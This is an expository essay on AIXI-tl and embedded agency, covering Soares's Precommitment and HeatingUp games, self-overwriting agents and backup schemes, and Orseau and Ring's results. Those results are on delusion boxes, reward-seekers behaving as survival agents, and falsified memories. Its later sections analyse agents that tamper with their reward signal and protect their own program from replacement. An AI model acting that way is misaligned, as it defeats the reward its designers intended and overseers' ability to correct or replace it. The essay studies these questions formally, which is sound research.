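| Hand-written winner | Right, wait, drop, lift, left | $100 |
| AIXI-tl, copying the winner | Right, wait, drop, lift, left | At most $1 |
| AIXI-tl, staying at home | Wait in every step | $1 |

The first two rows have the same commands but different results, which could not happen under the same-environment premise. The premise fails because Omega responds to the agent's code.

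Hutter's notation can describe the game if each program gets its own environment. Let $\mu_c$ be the environment that the robot faces when code $c$ is in its registers. With the code held fixed, $\mu_c$ responds only to actions, as the theory requires. Write $V(p, \mu_c)$ for the score that the actions of $p$ earn in that environment. Then

$$V(p, \mu_{\text{AIXI-tl}}) \le 1 \;\text{ for every program } p, \qquad V(\text{winner}, \mu_{\text{winner}}) = 100$$

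AIXI-tl's vote compares two programs within $\mu_{\text{AIXI-tl}}$ by what AIXI-tl would earn if it copied one or the other, and AIXI-tl may well do this perfectly. But someone deciding which program to install in the robot needs to compare $V(\text{AIXI-tl}, \mu_{\text{AIXI-tl}})$ with $V(\text{winner}, \mu_{\text{winner}})$, and Theorem 14 does not cover that comparison.

The theorem still holds in the game because its inequality is about claims, but it no longer indicates which program will earn more. The loss that a dualist AIXI-tl can suffer by switching between candidates would disappear with exact claims and generous limits. But in the Precommitment game, the $99 difference remains even if every candidate claims exactly what its actions would earn AIXI-tl.

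An even simpler example, which Soares gave in an earlier discussion, separates code from behavior completely. A robot in the right-hand cell holds a valuable item and stays put until a visitor has been in its cell for two turns. Then it reads the visitor's code. If the code is exactly the smallest program that never takes any action, the robot carries the item to the player's home cell. AIXI-tl can enter the cell and do nothing for the rest of the game, just as the smallest idle program would, but it earns nothing because its code is still AIXI-tl.

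As one reader pointed out in reply, AIXI would soon observe that standing still had failed and would discard every hypothesis that predicted success. But discarding them does not give AIXI-tl any new command to try.

Soares made these arguments in prose and with a simulator. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter set out to discuss rigorously the failures commonly attributed to AIXI as an embedded agent.

### Whether the game is fair

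Soares concedes that one can always construct a scenario that punishes a particular agent. An Omega that paid every program except AIXI-tl would do so, but we would learn little about intelligence from the result. He argues that the Precommitment game does not single out an agent in this way, because Omega trades with any program that adopts the layout it checks for. Intuitively, a sufficiently rational agent should be able to adopt that layout, especially since the robot is allowed to read Omega's code.

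This answers the complaint that the game singles out AIXI-tl, but part of that complaint still holds. In a mirror image of the game, Omega trades only with robots whose registers contain AIXI-tl. AIXI-tl can then learn to earn $100, while the hand-written program never gets more than $1. If both worlds are possible, no program earns the most in both, so no theorem can correctly rank one embodied program above all others in every world where the environment can read its code. AIXI-tl's lack of such a guarantee is therefore not a special weakness of its design. Any replacement guarantee has to restrict the worlds it covers or average over them, as definitions of optimality for programs inside the world do.

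One commenter argued that the hand-written winner's real advantage over AIXI-tl was that its author knew the rules. The commenter said that an agent that could rewrite itself but knew nothing about the game would probably wreck its own program long before it found the right layout. Soares himself calls the winner a hard-coded strategy and says it is hardly a rational agent. He replies that the game repeats indefinitely, so an ideal self-modifying agent should eventually work out what Omega wants.

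The commenter's point about inside knowledge explains losses in the early games. A specialist with inside knowledge also beats AIXI-tl at chess, or at anything else, while AIXI-tl is still learning. In those games AIXI-tl has a chance to catch up, because it earns the specialist's rewards if it makes the specialist's moves. In the Precommitment game it can know the rules perfectly and make every move and still not be rewarded, so inside knowledge can't explain a loss in the thousandth game.

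The complaint is much stronger against the idea that some general learning agent would succeed where AIXI-tl fails. Soares relies on intuition for this idea. He doesn't present such an agent, and he says it is not obvious how to turn AIXI-tl into one, or whether it can be done.

Another commenter blamed the component that turns AIXI-tl's output into physical effects. Any robot that runs AIXI-tl needs such a component, and Hutter's definition leaves its design open. If the component could not carry out the command "move right", every program would lose, however intelligent. In the commenter's view, Soares had likewise chosen a component that could not write to the registers and then blamed AIXI-tl for the result.

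The complaint is fair as far as AIXI-tl's reasoning goes, since nothing in the game shows that AIXI-tl chooses badly among the commands it has. But Soares answers that the optimality theorem would not hold under the other wiring either. A machine whose output can change its own program might stop being AIXI-tl after the first step, and results about AIXI-tl would then no longer apply to it. With the wiring Soares chose, AIXI-tl keeps its program and loses the $100.

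Readers also disagreed about whether to call this a failure. One said that was like calling a nuclear reactor a failure because it loses power as it heats up and so is no good as a bomb. The game settles whether the ranking predicts the agent's reward, but not whether an agent should be able to rewrite itself.

### The HeatingUp game

In the Precommitment game, the opponent demands a particular register layout. Soares accepts that this looks unrealistic, and says that he designed the game to make the failure clear. His other game requires no access to the code.

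A robot can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, and Omega can cooperate or defect. The payoffs in each round are:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 2 for each | 1 for each |
| Robot exploits | 3 for the robot, 0 for Omega | 1 for each |

The robot can exploit Omega only after a long calculation, and because the robot is a physical machine, the calculation produces heat that Omega can detect. Omega defects if the robot heats up and cooperates otherwise. Omega can safely cooperate with a cool robot and get 2, because the robot has not worked out how to exploit it. If the robot is hot, it may have worked this out, so Omega defects to guarantee itself 1 rather than risk getting 0.

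A program that outputs "cooperate" without calculating anything stays cool and earns 2 per round. AIXI-tl runs every program in its set $P$ in every cycle, so with large limits it always heats up. So Omega always defects against it, and AIXI-tl earns 1 per round whichever action it outputs.

The trivial cooperator may belong to $P$, and AIXI-tl may copy it in every round. Copying does not help, because AIXI-tl compares the candidates' claims only after all of them have finished running for the cycle, and by then the robot is hot. It cannot skip the calculation in rounds where calculation is harmful.

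The free-computation premise fails in this game because computing between cycles affects the reward. The same-environment premise also fails, because AIXI-tl faces an Omega that always defects and the cooperator faces one that always cooperates, even if the two agents output identical actions. As in the Precommitment game, AIXI-tl can learn its own situation accurately. It will correctly predict a payoff of 1 for either action.

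Heat can also make a larger machine earn less than a smaller one. Suppose Omega's sensor reacts when the robot takes more than a billion computing steps in a round. An AIXI-tl with $l = 10$ and $t = 1{,}000$ takes at most about a million steps, ignoring constant factors. It stays cool, and if it hasn't found the exploit in that time, it cooperates and earns 2. With $l = 30$ and $t$ equal to a million, it can take up to about $10^{15}$ steps, so using even a millionth of that allowance sets off the sensor and it earns 1. Theorem 14 places the larger machine above many more programs than the smaller one, yet the larger machine earns half as much.

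One commenter proposed a way for a hot robot to do better. It could run expensive calculations in every round but cooperate most of the time, so that its temperature would tell Omega nothing about its next move. Omega would then have a reason to give up its rule. If the robot cooperates in a fraction $c$ of the rounds and Omega always cooperates, their average payoffs are

$$\text{Omega: } 2c, \qquad \text{robot: } 2c + 3(1 - c) = 3 - c$$

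Omega gets 1 by defecting, so it does better to cooperate whenever $c$ is greater than 1/2. A robot that cooperates in 60 percent of the rounds would earn 2.4 on average, which is more than the cool cooperator's 2, and Omega would earn 1.2. Constant heat need not be a handicap for AIXI-tl against an Omega that adapts like this, although AIXI-tl would still have to discover the strategy.

Soares replied that his Omega openly follows a fixed rule, and that other strategies may work against an Omega that has not committed to one. His reply is sound for the game as he defined it. It also means that AIXI-tl's loss depends on a committed opponent and is not caused by physical heat alone.

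Another objection to both games is that it seems odd to hold AIXI-tl to a standard humans can't meet, since humans can't turn their brains into a fixed list of commands or stop their brains from giving off heat. Soares answers that a human limitation is no reason to stop caring about an ability, and that an ideal artificial agent should win the HeatingUp game. The objection also does little to defend AIXI-tl's ranking, because the theorem compares AIXI-tl with other programs, and a trivial program wins.

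Another participant doubted that humans are so limited, since a person could verifiably reduce their own mental capacity by sitting in a bath of ice water or taking a sedative. Similarly, if the robot had a command that opened a cooling vent, and the vent kept its temperature below Omega's threshold, AIXI-tl could learn that opening the vent raises its payoff from 1 to 2. Opening the vent would be an ordinary action that left AIXI-tl's program unchanged. AIXI-tl's loss in the HeatingUp game therefore depends on its body having no way to get rid of heat. No comparable accessory would help in the Precommitment game, where Omega requires AIXI-tl to stop running for a step.

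## AIXI-tl with its output wired to its own program

In the Precommitment game, AIXI-tl loses because no command can change its program. Connecting its output to the registers that hold its code would give it control over everything Omega inspects, but Soares says that such a machine does not necessarily obey the AIXI equations after the first step. The proofs about AIXI-tl assume that the machine keeps running AIXI-tl, and with this wiring, whether it does depends on its outputs.

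### From the first cycle to the second

In the Botworld robot, register 0 holds the running program. Suppose AIXI-tl's output goes to register 0 instead of the command register. After the set-up phase, the machine has its set $P$ of admitted candidates and an empty history. In cycle 1, it runs its vote and writes the winning action, as in Hutter's algorithm.

That action is a string of symbols, and it has overwritten Hutter's loop in the register from which the robot takes its instructions. In cycle 2 the robot runs the string as a program instead of returning to step 5 and holding another vote. The candidates may still be in other registers as data, which the new program can use or ignore.

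Let $c_k$ be the code that runs in cycle $k$ and $y_k$ its output, with $c_1$ equal to AIXI-tl. Then

$$c_{k+1} = c_k \;\text{ for a dualist agent}, \qquad c_{k+1} = y_k \;\text{ for the wired machine}$$

The left-hand equation is the persistence premise. The wired machine satisfies it only if AIXI-tl outputs its own code. That code is short enough to fit in an output, but a fresh copy would have to repeat the extremely long set-up phase. To avoid this, the output would also have to include the finished set $P$ and the history. The vote compares claimed rewards and has no separate term for keeping the program, so nothing in it favors such an output.

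Since the history is empty, the winning string depends only on the weights in the mixture and on what the candidates can prove. AlexMennen, commenting on Soares's argument, expected the resulting program to be useless with very high probability, because the agent starts without a good model of self-modification. AlexMennen added that every agent without detailed prior information has this problem, and that such an agent could succeed only if its program were too hard to change by accident before it had learned enough. Soares said only that he didn't know what properties the wired machine has and wasn't yet convinced they were good ones.

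### Which guarantees lapse

The ranking by claimed reward is the first guarantee to go. Definition 13 compares claims in every cycle, so for the wired machine to keep AIXI-tl's rank, its running code would have to satisfy

$$w^{c_k}_k \ge w^p_k \quad \text{for every cycle } k$$

for each rival $p$ within the limits. Theorem 14 establishes this inequality with AIXI-tl in place of $c_k$. The two statements are the same only while $c_k$ is AIXI-tl, which is certain only in cycle 1. The new code may not output a claim at all. If it does nothing and we count its silence as a claim of 0, then any simple routine that can prove it will earn something ranks above it.

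Soares's example of a useful result is that AIXI's model of its environment becomes more accurate as it receives more input. The convergence theorem behind this holds whichever program chooses the actions, so it still applies to the mixture ξ after the rewiring, but it doesn't help a machine that has stopped approximating ξ.

The wired machine is only guaranteed to run AIXI-tl for one cycle, which is also far too short for the theorem's limit on total squared error to constrain ξ's predictions. The squared error in a single cycle can't exceed 2, so if $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits, ξ could make the largest possible error for 346 cycles without exceeding the limit.

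The time bound depends on the timer in step 3, which limits how long the candidates run but not how long the programs they install run. A newly installed program may respond within a millisecond, or it may loop forever, so that cycle 3 never begins. The installed code can also be far longer than the limit of $l$ bits, because a 30-bit candidate that computes for a million steps can write close to a million symbols. The proofs in step 1 do not cover this code.

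Soares also points out that the new agent may not have a model of its environment. AIXI-tl keeps its knowledge of the world on its candidates' work tapes, and the new program need not read them. AIXI-tl could also output a string that the robot interprets as "halt", in which case the halted machine would have no model to improve.

### Four cycles with one irreversible action

If every output replaces the code, AIXI-tl is replaced after its first output. A milder wiring replaces the code only when the agent takes one particular action. Suppose the agent has four cycles and two actions. Action W gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the code unchanged. Action O gives a reward of 0.9 but also installs an idle program, which receives 0 in every later cycle.

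| Plan | Total if O is harmless | True total |
|---|---|---|
| O in every cycle | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| W once, then O | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| W twice, then O | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| W three times, then O | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| W in every cycle | 2.0 | 2.0 |

An agent that assumes O is harmless expects a reward of 3.6 but receives 0.9. The best plan earns 2.4 by taking W three times and then O, because there is no future reward to lose in the last cycle.

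A Bayesian agent would normally give some weight to both possibilities. Let $p$ be its weight on the true hypothesis, that O ends all later reward, and $1 - p$ its weight on the hypothesis that O is harmless. Taking O from the start has an expected total of

$$0.9 + (1 - p) \times 2.7 = 3.6 - 2.7p$$

Waiting until the last cycle to take O earns 2.4 under either hypothesis. The agent therefore waits only if $3.6 - 2.7p < 2.4$, which means $p > 4/9$. Plans that begin by taking W once or twice have the same threshold.

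A longer future does not make the agent more cautious, because the losses from both possible mistakes grow in proportion to the number of later cycles. After O, each later cycle is worth $0.9(1 - p)$ on average. After W, the agent can count on 0.5 per cycle and still take O at the end. This comparison is the same for 4 cycles as for 100. With 100 cycles, the agent loses 49.5 in reward if it takes a fatal O at the start, and 39.6 if it avoids a harmless O until the end.

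If the environment programs for the two hypotheses are equally long, $p$ is 1/2 and the agent holds back. If the program for the true hypothesis is one bit longer, $p$ is 1/3 and taking O from the start has an expected total of 2.7. A candidate that assigns 2.7 to this plan is a valid approximation, because 2.7 is the plan's expected reward under the mixture. It wins the vote against the plan worth 2.4, and the machine receives only 0.9, even though every step of the algorithm has worked as Hutter designed it.

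Taking W repeatedly does not change $p$, because both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.5 for it. Both also predict 0.9 for the cycle in which the agent first takes O. Their predictions differ only for later cycles, when the idle program is already running and AIXI-tl can no longer update its weights.

Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's lasting bias to a lack of exploration and mention that an extra exploration component or optimism could reduce it. Optimism roughly means acting as if the more favorable hypotheses were true. Here, either remedy would make the agent take O sooner.

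An agent can also lose reward by being too cautious. If the agent survives, always looks four cycles ahead, and has a $p$ above 4/9, it never takes O. If O is harmless, the agent then gives up 0.4 reward per cycle forever. AlexMennen argues that this problem isn't specific to AIXI. As in Hutter's heaven and hell example, no agent does as well as possible in every world with irreversible mistakes.

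That is a fair defense of AIXI-tl's decision to take O, but not of the optimality theorem. A dualist AIXI-tl can also make an irreversible mistake, but it still holds votes afterward. If some action still yields a reward of 0.3 per cycle, the agent can find that action and collect the reward, and by Theorem 14, its claims still rank above its rivals'. With the overwriting version of O, the same action may be available, but the idle program never takes it.

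### Weighing the change in advance

A world that runs the agent's output as code can still be an ordinary environment in Hutter's sense, one that turns actions into percepts. If AIXI's mixture contains it, the agent can account for the replacement of its program before it acts. A commenter named Cyan, who was mainly concerned with learning, gave the most detailed version of this reply to Soares. Cyan took Soares and others to be saying that humans could learn certain facts about their own bodies but AIXI could not, which Cyan thought implied that human learning was uncomputable.

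Cyan pointed out that some programs in the mixture simulate a robot in its surroundings, including the actuator that carries out its decisions. If something destroys the simulated actuator, the decisions stop having effects, but the program continues to predict what happens in the world. Cyan considered this no stranger than a person's ability to predict what will happen after they die.

AlexMennen had argued that AIXI's hypotheses all keep the agent separate from its environment. In response to Cyan, AlexMennen conceded that some of them describe worlds that stop responding to AIXI's output and respond instead to a computable approximation of AIXI. Another commenter called this approximation the "successor". In such a world, the original agent can influence later events only through what it does to the successor before losing control.

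If an output replaces the whole program, the environment is easy to construct. Let μ be an environment that responds to the robot's ordinary commands. A second environment, ν, uses μ as a component and works as follows:

1. Pass the agent's actions on to μ until one of them overwrites the program.
2. From then on, run the new program on each percept.
3. Send the new program's commands to μ and return the resulting percepts.
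4. Ignore everything the agent outputs after the replacement.

If μ is computable, ν is too and therefore belongs to the mixture. The program for ν only needs to add instructions for running code to the program for μ. The new code doesn't add to its length, because that code arrives as part of the agent's action. The added instructions reduce ν's weight relative to μ's by a fixed factor, which may still be large.

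Under ν, AIXI's action rule evaluates the replacement correctly. The formula still maximizes over each later action, but these actions have no effect, so maximizing over them doesn't change the result. The value of an overwriting output is its immediate reward plus the reward the new program will earn.

Suppose the four-cycle example has a third action, R, which gives a reward of 0.5 and installs a program that earns 0.8 per cycle. An agent with all its weight on the correct environment values R at $0.5 + 3 \times 0.8 = 2.9$. Taking W three times and then O is worth 2.4, and taking O immediately is worth 0.9, so the agent chooses R and receives 2.9. AIXI makes the right decision here even though the persistence premise is false, so it can sometimes take a change to its own program into account.

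Cyan later abandoned part of the argument. While describing such a simulation in detail, Cyan noticed that AIXI runs each environment program one step at a time and supplies the next action using its own maximization. If a simulated laser cut the robot in half, the robot's simulated output wire would still carry the action that AIXI supplied. Cyan called this the Cartesian boundary and conceded the point to Soares, but became uncertain again after reading an introduction to AIXI more closely.

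I think the concession went too far. The mixture contains programs that keep using AIXI's action after the laser has cut the wire, but it also contains programs that check whether the wire is intact and ignore the action if it isn't. The latter may be longer and so have less weight, but AIXI can represent what they describe.

AlexMennen still doubted that hypotheses of this kind would have enough weight. A program that simulates a close copy of AIXI has to match the real agent's actions over an ever longer history, so the approximation has to become more accurate and its description longer. ν avoids this problem because it receives the old agent's actions as input instead of simulating the agent. However, ν must have enough weight before the first replacement, when AIXI needs it. Soares described his concern about how AIXI learns as a problem with priors, the weights an agent starts with,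 and not with its rule for updating them. The threshold of 4/9 is a small example of that problem.

#### Changes that depend on the old code

The construction of ν is simple because the output contains the entire new program. A patch, by contrast, changes part of the old program and leaves the rest. The next program then depends on both:

$$c_{k+1} = F(c_k, y_k)$$

where $F$ is the rule by which the robot applies the patch. For instance, one altered instruction could make AIXI-tl select the lowest claim in step 6 instead of the highest. To predict what happens next, an environment program has to contain the old code, apply the patch and run the result.

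AIXI's mixture generally can't include the correct environment, because most patched versions of an uncomputable agent are also uncomputable. AIXI-tl is computable and its code is short, so its mixture can include the correct environment. But the cand​idate programs must evaluate that environment with only $t$ steps per cycle, and a patched AIXI-tl may need around $2^l \cdot t$ steps for one of its own cycles. For $l = 30$, that is about a billion times what a candidate has, so the candidate can't simulate the patched machine. It would need a proof that avoids running all the programs the machine runs.

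Suppose a patch yields a reward of 0.3 in the first cycle and improves AIXI-tl so that it receives 0.8 in each of the remaining three, for a total of 2.7. If no candidate can prove more than the immediate reward, none can safely claim more than 0.3 for the patch. The patch then loses the vote to an alternative plan worth 2.4, and AIXI-tl rejects the improvement.

AIXI-tl can reject a good patch for lack of proof and still accept a fatal one. A candidate that proposes a harmful patch can have a high provable claim if the value comes from other environments in the mixture, where the patch is harmless. This happens with O when $p$ is 1/3.

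#### Learning after the change

When AIXI evaluates the replacement program R in advance, it uses its current weights. If R earns 0.2 per cycle instead of the predicted 0.8, AIXI-tl has already been replaced and can't detect the error. It could choose a successor that can learn, but it must choose using only the evidence available before the replacement. As AlexMennen observed, a hypothesis that correctly predicts what happens after a modification doesn't help if the agent has to decide before seeing any of it.

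The agent may have indirect evidence from other robots. If it sees another robot take O and go idle, hypotheses that apply the same rule to both robots gain weight relative to those that treat O as harmless. As Cyan suggested, a program can learn a good deal about its own hardware this way. But the fully wired machine first replaces its program in cycle 1, before it has observed anything.

An AIXI-tl that sits outside Botworld and outputs programs for the robot to run still exists after one of them fails, so it can try another in the next game. The wired machine cannot try again, because the first program it outputs replaces it.

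#### Good programs without short proofs

Even with a complete replacement and a suitable mixture, a candidate's claim about the successor's rewards must be provable. To claim 2.9 for R, the candidate must establish that the installed program will earn 0.8 in each remaining cycle. This may be easy if the program is a fixed routine with a few instructions, but it is much harder if the program's success depends on what it learns later or if its calculations take far longer than $t$ steps.

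Suppose the agent can install either a routine that provably earns 0.5 per cycle or a learning program that would earn 0.8, though none of the candidate programs can prove it. Both choices give the same immediate reward. The vote favors the routine, although the learning program would earn 0.9 more over the next three cycles. Hutter acknowledged that a program might act well without being able to justify its actions in time. When the action is to install a successor, this bias toward provable rewards can affect every later cycle, because there may be no later vote to reverse the choice.

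A new copy of AIXI-tl would be especially hard to justify as a successor. The candidate can't simulate the copy within the time limit. It also can't rely on the copy's claims, because AIXI-tl is not itself a valid approximation, as the example of programs A and B showed. The candidate would need a separate proof about the whole sequence of votes.

### Restoring AIXI-tl from a backup

Another commenter proposed a way to let AIXI-tl rewrite the robot's memory without losing AIXI-tl. The robot runs it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one, and a fixed program around it does the following in each round:

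1. Give the virtual AIXI-tl the robot's current configuration as an observation.
2. Read its output, which is a new program for the robot.
3. Save a backup of the current machine state somewhere the new program can't reach.
4. Load the new program and run it to completion.
5. Reload the backup and begin the next round.

To make this safe, the commenter suggested writing the output programs in a total language, where every program halts. The language would give no direct access to the backup, and the surrounding program would end each output with an instruction to reload it. From AIXI-tl's point of view, it is an ordinary dualist agent whose actions are robot configurations. The commenter concluded that Soares was wrong to say a machine running AIXI-tl cannot rewrite its code.

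The proposal answers Soares's claim that no AIXI-tl can win the Precommitment game. Omega accepts any code after the required layout, including an instruction to reload AIXI-tl, provided that the total language allows the wait loops Omega demands. The robot rewrites its registers, but AIXI-tl remains the same. Any improvement an output made to the voting procedure would disappear when the robot reloaded the backup. The scheme satisfies the persistence premise by preventing AIXI-tl from permanently modifying itself.

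The premise that memory stays intact also depends on the backup. The robot has to save every candidate's work tape along with the history. With $l = 30$ there may be about a billion candidates, so if each stores only a kilobyte, the backup takes up about a terabyte.

The observation in step 1 must also leave out AIXI-tl's own memory. Otherwise, each observation would contain the record of all previous observations, and adding it to that record would at least double the record's size every round. This omission is part of the reason the commenter's AIXI-tl does not know that the robot it programs is also running AIXI-tl.

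The free-computation premise still does not hold. AIXI-tl counts one cycle for each output, but the program it outputs may keep the robot busy for many steps of world time. Suppose that in the four-cycle example, O's idle program wastes one step before the robot reloads the backup. Starting with O is then no longer fatal, and the agent can complete two rounds of O in four steps of world time and earn a total of 1.8, twice what it earned without a backup.

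AIXI-tl may still never learn to prefer W. If it receives one reward per round, O looks better because it earns 0.9 and W earns 0.5. But O takes two steps, so it earns only 0.45 per step, less than W. The commenter noted that any amount of time can pass between AIXI-tl's cycles without AIXI-tl counting it. To correct this, the surrounding program could report the wasted step as a separate cycle with a reward of 0. If AIXI-tl then learned after one trial that O wastes the next cycle, it could earn 0.9, 0, 0.5 and 0.9, for a total of 2.3, close to the 2.4 for the best plan without a backup.

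The same-environment premise can also still fail, because other agents may respond to the backup. The commenter acknowledged that an Omega might restrict where the robot keeps the backup or what it contains. As a partial answer, AIXI-tl's outputs could include their own backup and restore procedures. A type checker, which verifies certain properties of code before it runs, could confirm that these procedures work. AIXI-tl could then choose a strategy to suit the situation, such as moving the backup to a hard drive if Omega wants a particular register empty. The type checker would also have to remain unchanged.

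Soares agreed that someone could probably make a useful version of AIXI-tl with access to its program registers, but he thought this was a backward way to study self-modification, since researchers could use a model designed for that purpose. The backup scheme partly supports his view, because it makes AIXI-tl usable by keeping its program out of reach of its own actions. The commenter also conceded that the environment could interfere with the backup, and that AIXI-tl would not understand that it could die. The type checker can rule out an output that erases the backup, but it can't stop another robot from erasing it.

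## Agents whose program and memory the world can rewrite

A type checker can stop AIXI-tl's own outputs from erasing its backup, but people also install updates on the computer that runs AIXI-tl, and its hardware can fail. The AI researchers Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring used Hutter's theory to study agents in this position in four papers from 2011 and 2012. They first considered a world that can only read the agent's program, then one that can overwrite the program or the memory, and finally one that also runs the program. The work won awards at the Artificial General Intelligence conference in both years, according to MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*.

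### The simpleton gambit

A world that can read the agent's program can make rewards depend on it. Orseau and Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011) uses such a world for a thought experiment called the simpleton gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it as an offer of more reward than the agent could get any other way, on condition that the agent turns itself into a program that only ever takes one default action. An agent that maximises utility therefore accepts. If it is mistaken about the offer, it ends up with very little reward and can no longer do anything about it.

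Suppose 100 cycles remain and the agent can earn a reward of 0.8 per cycle with its present program, for a total of 80. The world appears to offer 1 per cycle if the agent becomes a simpleton. If the offer is genuine with probability $p$, and a simpleton otherwise earns nothing, the expected total from accepting is $100p$, so the agent should accept when $p$ is above 0.8. At $p = 0.9$ it accepts, with a 10% chance of earning nothing instead of 80.

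In the gambit, a higher rank does not mean a higher reward, even when the offer is genuine. To earn the most, a high-ranked program has to replace itself with a simpleton, which has the lowest rank if it always claims 0. As in the Precommitment game, AIXI-tl gains nothing by copying the winner's actions.

### When the world returns the next program

In the fully wired machine, the agent's output became its next program. In Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the world can replace the program the agent chooses. In each cycle, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a proposal for its next program. The world then returns an observation $o$ and the program $c$ that will run next, which may be the proposal, the old program or something else. A device outside the world runs $c$ infinitely fast, so the free-computation premise still holds.

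The agent's initial program picks the action $a$ with the highest value after history $h$, where

$$v(h, a) = \sum_{o,\,c} \rho(o, c \mid h, a)\,\big[\, w \cdot u(h') + v(h', c(h')) \,\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the agent's probability for each result, $h'$ is the history with the new cycle added, and $u$ is its utility, weighted by $w$ according to how far ahead the cycle lies. AIXI's rule maximizes over the next action, whereas this rule uses $c(h')$, the action that the returned program would take, so the agent can plan without the persistence premise. If it predicts that the world will return an idle program, it plans on the assumption that it will be idle from then on. It judges that behavior by its present utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) imposes the same condition on agents that choose their next policy directly.

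Ring and Orseau compare four agents that value different things. They give each one a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to alter what it observes. The box represents any shortcut an agent might use to tamper with its inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers its reward.

| Agent | What it values | Use of the box | When the world can rewrite its program |
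|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Sets the reward to 1 | Acts like a survival agent, under two conditions |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, once | Forges them if that is quicker | Depends on the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Feeds itself a predictable stream | Much like a survival agent, but blind |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many environments as possible | Avoids constant use | Protects its program in order to keep learning |

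Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would probably resist tampering with its reward. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeker will tamper once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be its probability that there is a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using one. Setting the box to 1 is worth more than $P$ per cycle. Leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes a reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

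$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

With an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. A goal-seeker may need far less confidence, because its utility halves with every cycle of delay. If forging success with the box takes three cycles and actually achieving the goal takes ten, a probability above $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8 percent, is enough. Only the knowledge-seeker has a lasting reason to leave the box alone, because it can learn nothing about the world behind the box from a stream it programs itself.

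AIXI-tl's theorem still holds when the agent has the box. A candidate that plans to set its own reward to 1 can claim a high value if it can prove that the box works, and after it wins the vote, the machine receives that reward. The candidate's rank therefore matches the reward it earns, although that reward no longer measures what the designers wanted.

### The reward-seeker as a survival agent

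An agent with a working delusion box has nothing left to gain except more time. To make this precise, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which receives a utility of 1 in each cycle where its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. They show that a reward-seeker that knows its world has the same utility as the survival agent under two conditions.

The argument assumes that the only possible programs are the reward-seeker itself and a simpleton that sets the box to output 0 forever. It also assumes that the box can change the reward while passing on the rest of the observation, including the true reward, so using it doesn't blind the agent. The reward-seeker then sets its reward to 1 for as long as it runs, and the reward is 0 if the simpleton replaces it. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function.

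This argument depends on the restriction to two programs. If the world could also install a third program that only held the box at 1, the reward-seeker would lose no reward by being replaced, while the survival agent would lose everything. The reward-seeker needs to preserve some program that keeps the reward high, and its own code matters only if no other program will do that. Ring and Orseau consider their case representative of reasonable circumstances, and expect an agent that has to learn its world to behave the same way in the limit. They present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems.

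In one example world, action 0 deletes a learning survival agent's program for one step and then restores it, while action 1 does no harm. Once the agent thinks this world is likely enough, it never tries action 0 again, so it will not find out if action 0 later becomes harmless or even useful.

The prediction-seeker faces a harder trade-off, because its box has to replace real observations with predictable ones. It must look at the world to detect threats to its program, but looking exposes it to surprises, which it counts as errors. A goal-seeker may look for a safe place first and use the box afterwards, or it may pursue its goal without the box if that is less dangerous. The knowledge-seeker also protects its program, since a simpleton learns nothing. But keeping its program intact does not guarantee learning, so it has reasons to act beyond survival, and Ring and Orseau conclude that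 it may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their conclusion concerns resistance to self-deception, and they do not argue that an agent that values only knowledge would do anything people want.

### Counterfeit memories

A world that can't change the agent's program may still alter the history on which the program acts. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops the assumption that the agent's memory stays intact, and lets the world write all of it in every cycle. An ordinary world adds the latest action and percept to the record, but this setup also allows worlds that delete or fabricate long stretches of it.

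The agent can check its memory only by using its knowledge of its own policy. If the record contains an action that the agent would not have taken in that situation, the record is false. Orseau and Ring show that a world can easily pass this check. For example, the world can let the agent act normally for ten cycles, then delete the last five and change the final remaining observation. Every recorded action is still one the agent would have taken. If the world repeats this for 1,000 cycles, it makes 100 alterations, and the agent remembers only about 500 cycles.

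A reliable clock would reveal the missing time, but it would not reveal that the world had replaced the observations in a record without changing its length. This replacement goes undetected only if the recorded actions match how the agent would have responded to the false observations. In some environments, reward-seekers and prediction-seekers settle into computable behavior, after which a world can alter their records without limit. Orseau and Ring argue that a world can deceive the knowledge-seeker only finitely often before the record becomes inconsistent, because no program can keep predicting the knowledge-seeker's actions. They add that the argument has a gap, since a world might transform a real record into a false one without predicting anything.

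AIXI-tl is the easiest of all to deceive, because it is computable from the first cycle. A world with enough computing power can run AIXI-tl on any invented series of percepts, record its actions, and install the result as its memory, including the contents of the candidates' work tapes. These false memories would contain only actions that AIXI-tl would have taken given those percepts. Encrypting the memory is not a general solution, because the agent can do so only in worlds that let it write there.

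#### A world in which only random behavior succeeds

Orseau and Ring also prove that a world that resets memory can defeat every deterministic agent. It works as follows:

1. After cycles 1 and 2, the world gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent with the same memory, M.
2. From cycle 3 on, it compares each action with the action in cycle 2.
3. If they match, the reward is 0 and the memory becomes M again. If they differ, the reward is 1.

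A deterministic agent starts cycle 3 with the memory it had at the start of cycle 2, so it takes the same action, receives 0 and returns to M, and it repeats this in every later cycle. An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin in every cycle earns 1/2 on average. For $n$ actions, Orseau and Ring give the average as $1/n$, but their construction yields $1 - 1/n$, since only one action in $n$ fails. The formulas agree when $n$ is 2, and the difference doesn't affect the theorem, which requires only an average above zero.

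The loss comes entirely from the damaged memory. With an intact record, a deterministic agent could notice that its action in cycle 2 no longer earns a reward, switch to another, and receive a reward of 1 in every cycle after that. The coin must also be truly random. A pseudorandom generator computes its next number from a stored one, and the world would reset the stored number along with everything else.

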